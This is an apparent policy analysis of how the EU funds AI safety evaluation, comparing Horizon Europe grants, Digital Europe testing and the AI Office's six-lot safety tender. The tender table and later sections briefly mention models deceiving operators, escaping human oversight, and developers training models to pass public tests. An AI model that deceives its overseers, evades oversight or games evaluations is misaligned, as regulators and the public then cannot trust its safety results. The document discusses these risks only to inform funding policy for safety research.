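The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, must agree on the new programmes. On 10 November 2026, Parliament's Industry, Research and Energy Committee adopted its positions on both. The table gives the budgets in current prices, as reported in two 2026 Brussels Times articles, *MEPs back €30b budget increase to tackle EU's critical energy and defence* and *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation*.

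| | Commission's proposal | Committee's position | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Competitiveness Fund | €234.3 billion | €264.35 billion | 61 to 13, with 12 abstentions |
| Horizon Europe | €175 billion | €200 billion | 67 to 1, with 18 abstentions |

The committee accepted the general plan but wanted stronger protection for research. It called for firm budget guarantees for the European Research Council and the European Innovation Council, and warned against any loss of independence for either body. The European Innovation Council helps move innovations from the laboratory towards the market. René Repasi, one of the members leading Parliament's work on Horizon Europe, argued that researchers are the best judges of which questions have the most long-term potential.

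The committee also proposed a council of at least 30 independent experts to advise on research priorities, partnership topics and the allocation of money, and to help draft calls. This could affect Adra, which currently does much of this work for AI. Independent experts would probably have fewer conflicts of interest than an association whose members apply for the grants, but they might know less about what industry is ready to use.

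The committee also wants a "fast track to innovation" in Horizon Europe. This would speed up research and innovation projects, but a team with a finished result could still have to wait for deployment money from the fund.

National governments have yet to settle the budget. In June 2026 the Council agreed a partial negotiating position on Horizon Europe (Kostaki, 2026), and on 15 October the European Council (2026), made up of national leaders, adopted conclusions on the next long-term budget. But talks with Parliament on Horizon Europe can start only when governments adopt a mandate that includes overall funding levels. Those levels are being negotiated as part of the whole EU budget, which *The EU's long-term budget for 2028–2034* (Council of the EU, 2026) puts at nearly €2 trillion.

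The committee expected the full Parliament to approve its mandate on the Competitiveness Fund at the session of 23 to 26 November. Members also debated the continuing budget negotiations that month, according to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026).

A late agreement on the new fund would delay its first grants. The EU adopted the current Digital Europe regulation in April 2021, four months into the budget period, and the first project started more than a year later. If the new fund followed the same timetable, its first projects would start in mid-2029, about two years after Digital Europe's last calls.

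## Where trustworthy-AI research should sit

"Trustworthy AI" is the EU's term for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. Some of this work, such as developing ways to explain a medical tool's results, can move from a university to a company in the usual way. Safety evaluation of general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and AI agents, is harder to assign to one programme because one of its main users is a regulator, and the tests it needs often don't exist yet.

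The AI Office, a directorate of DG CNECT, regulates these models under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which came into force in August 2024. Companies that provide the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the risk that a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers. According to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the office's enforcement powers apply from 2 August 2026. It can request access to a model for testing, request the model's withdrawal, or fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover.

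### Research topics in Horizon Europe

Trustworthy AI has been part of the AI, Data and Robotics Partnership from the start. The first specific objective in Adra's memorandum with the Commission is to strengthen science in trustworthy AI, and the second is to master the essential technologies. The partners also agreed to work towards aligning laws, standards and regulation.

The topic closest to the AI Office's needs is HORIZON-CL4-2025-04-DIGITAL-EMERGING-04, which opened in June 2025 with €7 million for two projects. Ideal-ist's *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks* gives the details. Researchers can forecast abilities that emerge in new models, measure abilities that have economic value or could be misused, or explain the mechanisms behind them. The risks include cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Projects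 start at technology readiness level 2, when a technology is still a concept, and should reach level 5. The Commission expects the results to support the AI Office's enforcement work, among other outcomes.

Of the 28 proposals, 20 met the quality threshold, and together they requested €75.2 million. The Commission chose two and put one on a reserve list. The cut-off was 14.5 points out of 15, and the success rate was 7%, about half the Horizon Europe average. If the scores are a fair guide, Europe has many more teams able to do this research than the topic could fund.

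A topic in the same call, HORIZON-CL4-2025-04-DIGITAL-EMERGING-07, has €30 million for new general-purpose models that combine several ways of learning. According to CORDIS, they are needed partly because current models fail to recognise their own limits. Success would make AI more reliable but also more capable. Under HORIZON-CL4-2027-04-DIGITAL-EMERGING-11, which CORDIS's *EU Frontier AI Initiative* describes, researchers will explicitly pursue both aims by training a state-of-the-art model while strengthening safety and saving energy.

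It is hard to say how much Horizon Europe spends on safety because a single call can fund trustworthy AI alongside other technologies. EU4Moldova's *Horizon Europe* (2026) reports a €221.8 million call for trustworthy AI services, data services and the EU's strategic autonomy that also covers robotics, quantum technology, photonics and virtual worlds.

### Testing in Digital Europe

Digital Europe's work on trustworthy AI is largely testing. Developers can take a product to a Testing and Experimentation Facility before it goes on sale. The AI Office also helps them gain access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can try out a system under a regulator's supervision, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. Once a product is on the market, national authorities may need to check that it complies with the AI Act, and the EU plans Union Testing Facilities to help them.

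The European Commission's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* (2024) offered a €1.5 million Digital Europe grant. It required the winner to develop and try out a way of testing whether AI systems comply with the law, train officials and contribute to technical standards. At the end, the winner had to deliver a validated set of tests and recommendations for a permanent facility. Even this small project therefore involved developing new methods as well as deploying them.

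### The AI Office's safety tender

In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for €9.08 million of technical help with general-purpose models. The money comes from Digital Europe, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. The tender has six lots, and *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) lists their budgets.

| Lot | Subject | Budget (€ million) |
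|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN risks | 1.80 |
| 2 | Cyber offence | 2.00 |
| 3 | Loss of control, such as a model that deceives its operators | 1.80 |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation of people | 1.20 |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | 1.20 |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | 1.08 |

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* (2025), sets similar tasks for the first five lots. Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to build a risk model, which describes how AI could lead to a particular harm and includes scenarios and thresholds. They fit existing public tests into this framework and develop new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". They also write a standard procedure for assessing risks and regularly brief officials on new AI models and incidents.

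The Commission can order more complex studies when it needs them, such as red-teaming and uplift studies. In red-teaming, specialists try to make a model behave dangerously. In an uplift study, researchers measure how much better people perform a harmful task with the model's help. Lot 6 provides the software, cloud support and methods for testing agents, which carry out multi-step tasks.

A group led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, won Lot 1. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) lists SecureBio and SaferAI as partners and GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. The work will take three years. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on Lot 4.

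Technopolis Group won the contract on sociotechnical risks, which runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028. Its collaborators include the research organisation TNO, the group Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis also worked on the interim study of Digital Europe. That study covered only the years before the tender, but the firm would have a conflict of interest if it evaluated the programme's later years.

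### Research bought as a service

FAR.AI calls its contract "technical safety research", and the description fits much of the work. SecureBio (2026) will develop new biological evaluations and compare AI performance with human experts' performance. Its staff will have to design tasks, recruit experts and work out whether a high score means a model would be dangerous outside the test. A university team could do the same work with a Horizon Europe grant, and the 2025 research topic covers some of the same risks.

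| | Horizon Europe topic | AI Office tender |
|---|---|---|
| EU money | €7 million | €9.08 million |
| Form | Grants | Service contracts |
| Risks named | Mainly CBRN and cyber | CBRN, cyber, loss of control, manipulation, sociotechnical |
| Access to results | Open, unless there is a good reason to restrict it | New evaluation tools private to the Commission |
| From deadline to start | Up to about eight months | About five months for Lot 5 |

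Some of the tender looks like deployment, since SecureBio will also supply its existing Virology Capabilities Test and Lot 6 includes ordinary software and cloud services. But a new test for loss of control is far from the proven technology that Digital Europe is supposed to spread, because researchers still have to establish which behaviour in a test would show that a model might escape human oversight.

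The Commission can reasonably argue that it needs these services to enforce the law, just as a food safety agency may have to pay for new research before it can set a limit on a chemical. But that argument depends on who will use the results, while the law divides the two programmes mainly by the kind of activity.

### Keeping the work in Horizon Europe

The partnership's objectives place trustworthy-AI science in Horizon Europe but give no reason against funding it elsewhere. The argument here is reconstructed from the programme's rules, and Adra, or academic networks such as ELLIS and CAIRNE (formerly CLAIRE), might put it differently.

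Open research allows other scientists to find mistakes. A model may fail a safety test because the researchers gave it poor instructions, or pass because the answers were in its training data. Outsiders can discover this only if they can examine the test. Horizon Europe can also cover a university's full eligible costs. University researchers can study questions that no regulator has asked, such as how a dangerous ability forms inside a model. René Repasi's case for trusting researchers' judgement would apply here, although he was speaking about research in general.

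However, if a test is public, a developer can train its model to pass it, perhaps by accident, and a detailed test about biological weapons could itself be dangerous to publish. CORDIS's *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks* lets projects restrict access for a legitimate reason, but their proposals must then explain how model providers, among others, will get the results. Restricting access keeps dangerous material away from the public, but a company could still see the test that will be used on its own model.

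Research projects are also slow compared with progress in AI. The European Commission cites work by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete alone doubles within months. A project's test questions may therefore become too easy before the project ends, though a sound method for writing and scoring them should last longer.

Another problem is that the evaluation topic's eligibility rule may exclude some of the most experienced teams. According to Ideal-ist, only organisations from the EU and eight other countries, including the United Kingdom but not the United States, could take part. The Commission says that most of the leading external evaluators of unreleased models are based outside the EU. The rule does, however, help Europe build its own expertise.

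### Moving it closer to the regulator

The Commission's recent plans come closest to the second position. In its July 2026 action plan, it promised a dedicated call to establish an EU evaluation capacity in 2027. This capacity must cover cybersecurity, and it would support the AI Office and give model providers a European option when they need an outside evaluation.

Some people in the AI safety field also want specialists to do more work for the regulator. SamuelK, who works for a company that helps bidders for public contracts, urged AI safety groups to compete for the tender. He complained that the usual consultants won such contracts because they knew the paperwork, though most lacked AI expertise. Lot 1 of the tender went to the kind of specialists he wanted, and Lot 5 went to a consultancy with long experience of EU contracts. He did not compare Digital Europe with Horizon Europe.

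A contract with the regulator solves the problem of secrecy, and officials can use the results as soon as they arrive. Contractors started work at most a few months sooner after their deadline than grant-funded researchers. Bids for the tender were due on 25 August 2025, and Technopolis began work in January. The Horizon Europe topic closed on 2 October 2025, and the Commission had up to eight months to sign the grants. The AI Office's ability to order an extra study when a new model appears is more useful than the gain in speed, since a research team largely follows the plan in its proposal.

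Bidders for the tender need no matching funds, unlike applicants for Digital Europe's simple grants, because the tender is procurement. The Commission pays an agreed price for the service, which can include bidders' full salaries and overheads. Bidders must compete on cost, and they may lose money if the work takes longer than expected. Nonprofits and academics are among those doing the work.

If the Commission funded the evaluation capacity planned for 2027 through a simple grant, the host might turn to AI companies for matching funds. This would raise the same doubts about neutrality as at the European Digital Media Observatory. A service contract or a fully funded grant would avoid this.

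Private tests still need outside checks, particularly if a company could be fined over the result. The AI Act's Scientific Panel could provide some of these checks. Its 60 independent experts advise on evaluation methods, according to the European Commission, and two of them work at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026). If members could examine the private tests in confidence, they might catch errors that officials and contractors had missed. This would be a weaker check than letting any laboratory repeat the tests, but much better than no review.

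The AI Office also needs staff who can run and update the tests after the contracts end. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, replied that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The staff have some practical experience. In a joint exercise of national AI safety institutes in July 2025, the AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests of agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

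The European Commission expects to fill about 40 more enforcement posts in 2027, if the budget allows. Its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) includes posts for technology specialists who would develop and run evaluations. Their first contracts would last one year and could be extended to six years in total. Recruitment may be difficult because the AI Office has to compete with technology companies. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, has warned that national governments are short of money and are losing experts to these companies, which pay better, as the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reports.

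Even with better staffing, a regulator would not be the right place for all safety research. The tender pays for measuring risks, but the AI Office has much less reason to fund basic research into training methods that would make models safer.

### One line of funding from research to use

A single funding line would let a team start with an open research question and finish with a test that the AI Office could use. The Commission has proposed joining research and deployment for all digital technology through the European Competitiveness Fund. Its 2026 action plan applies the idea to software security through a "Grand Challenge", in which companies, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure would develop AI that helps repair software flaws, then test it in realistic conditions. Applying the same model to safety evaluation would go beyond these plans, but it would not need a new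 department, because the AI Office already contains both a unit for excellence in AI and robotics and the AI safety unit.

The Commission has also ordered a study of what to fund next. *Study on the EU's critical digital capacities deployment beyond 2027* (Izsak, Simmonds and colleagues, 2026) assesses four investment options. Two focus on competitiveness, one through productivity and the other through resilience. A third follows the "AI Continent" plan to build up European AI, and the fourth follows stakeholders' priorities. Safety evaluation could reasonably be funded under the resilience option, since it gives early warning of dangerous models. Under the AI Continent option, it would probably have to compete with supercomputers and model development for money.

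That competition would be very unequal. The Commission estimates that Europe needs hundreds of billions of euros of investment, much of it private, to develop its own frontier AI. A few million euros for evaluation would be easy to overlook beside such sums, so a joint programme would need a protected budget for safety.

The Commission could also end up judging a model it helped create. It has chosen the EUROPA consortium to build an open-source frontier model using EU supercomputers. If that model became powerful enough to pose systemic risks, the AI Office would have to supervise it. This conflict of interest would exist under any of the three arrangements, but it would be harder to manage if the same officials funded the model and commissioned its safety tests.

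Even with a single budget, someone would have to decide which results to publish. Researchers could publish their methods for designing and scoring a test, while the AI Office kept the questions private and replaced them regularly. Horizon Europe grants suit the research on methods, and service contracts suit the upkeep of the private questions. A joint call could link the two by reserving money for the AI Office to hire a team once other scientists had checked the team's method.
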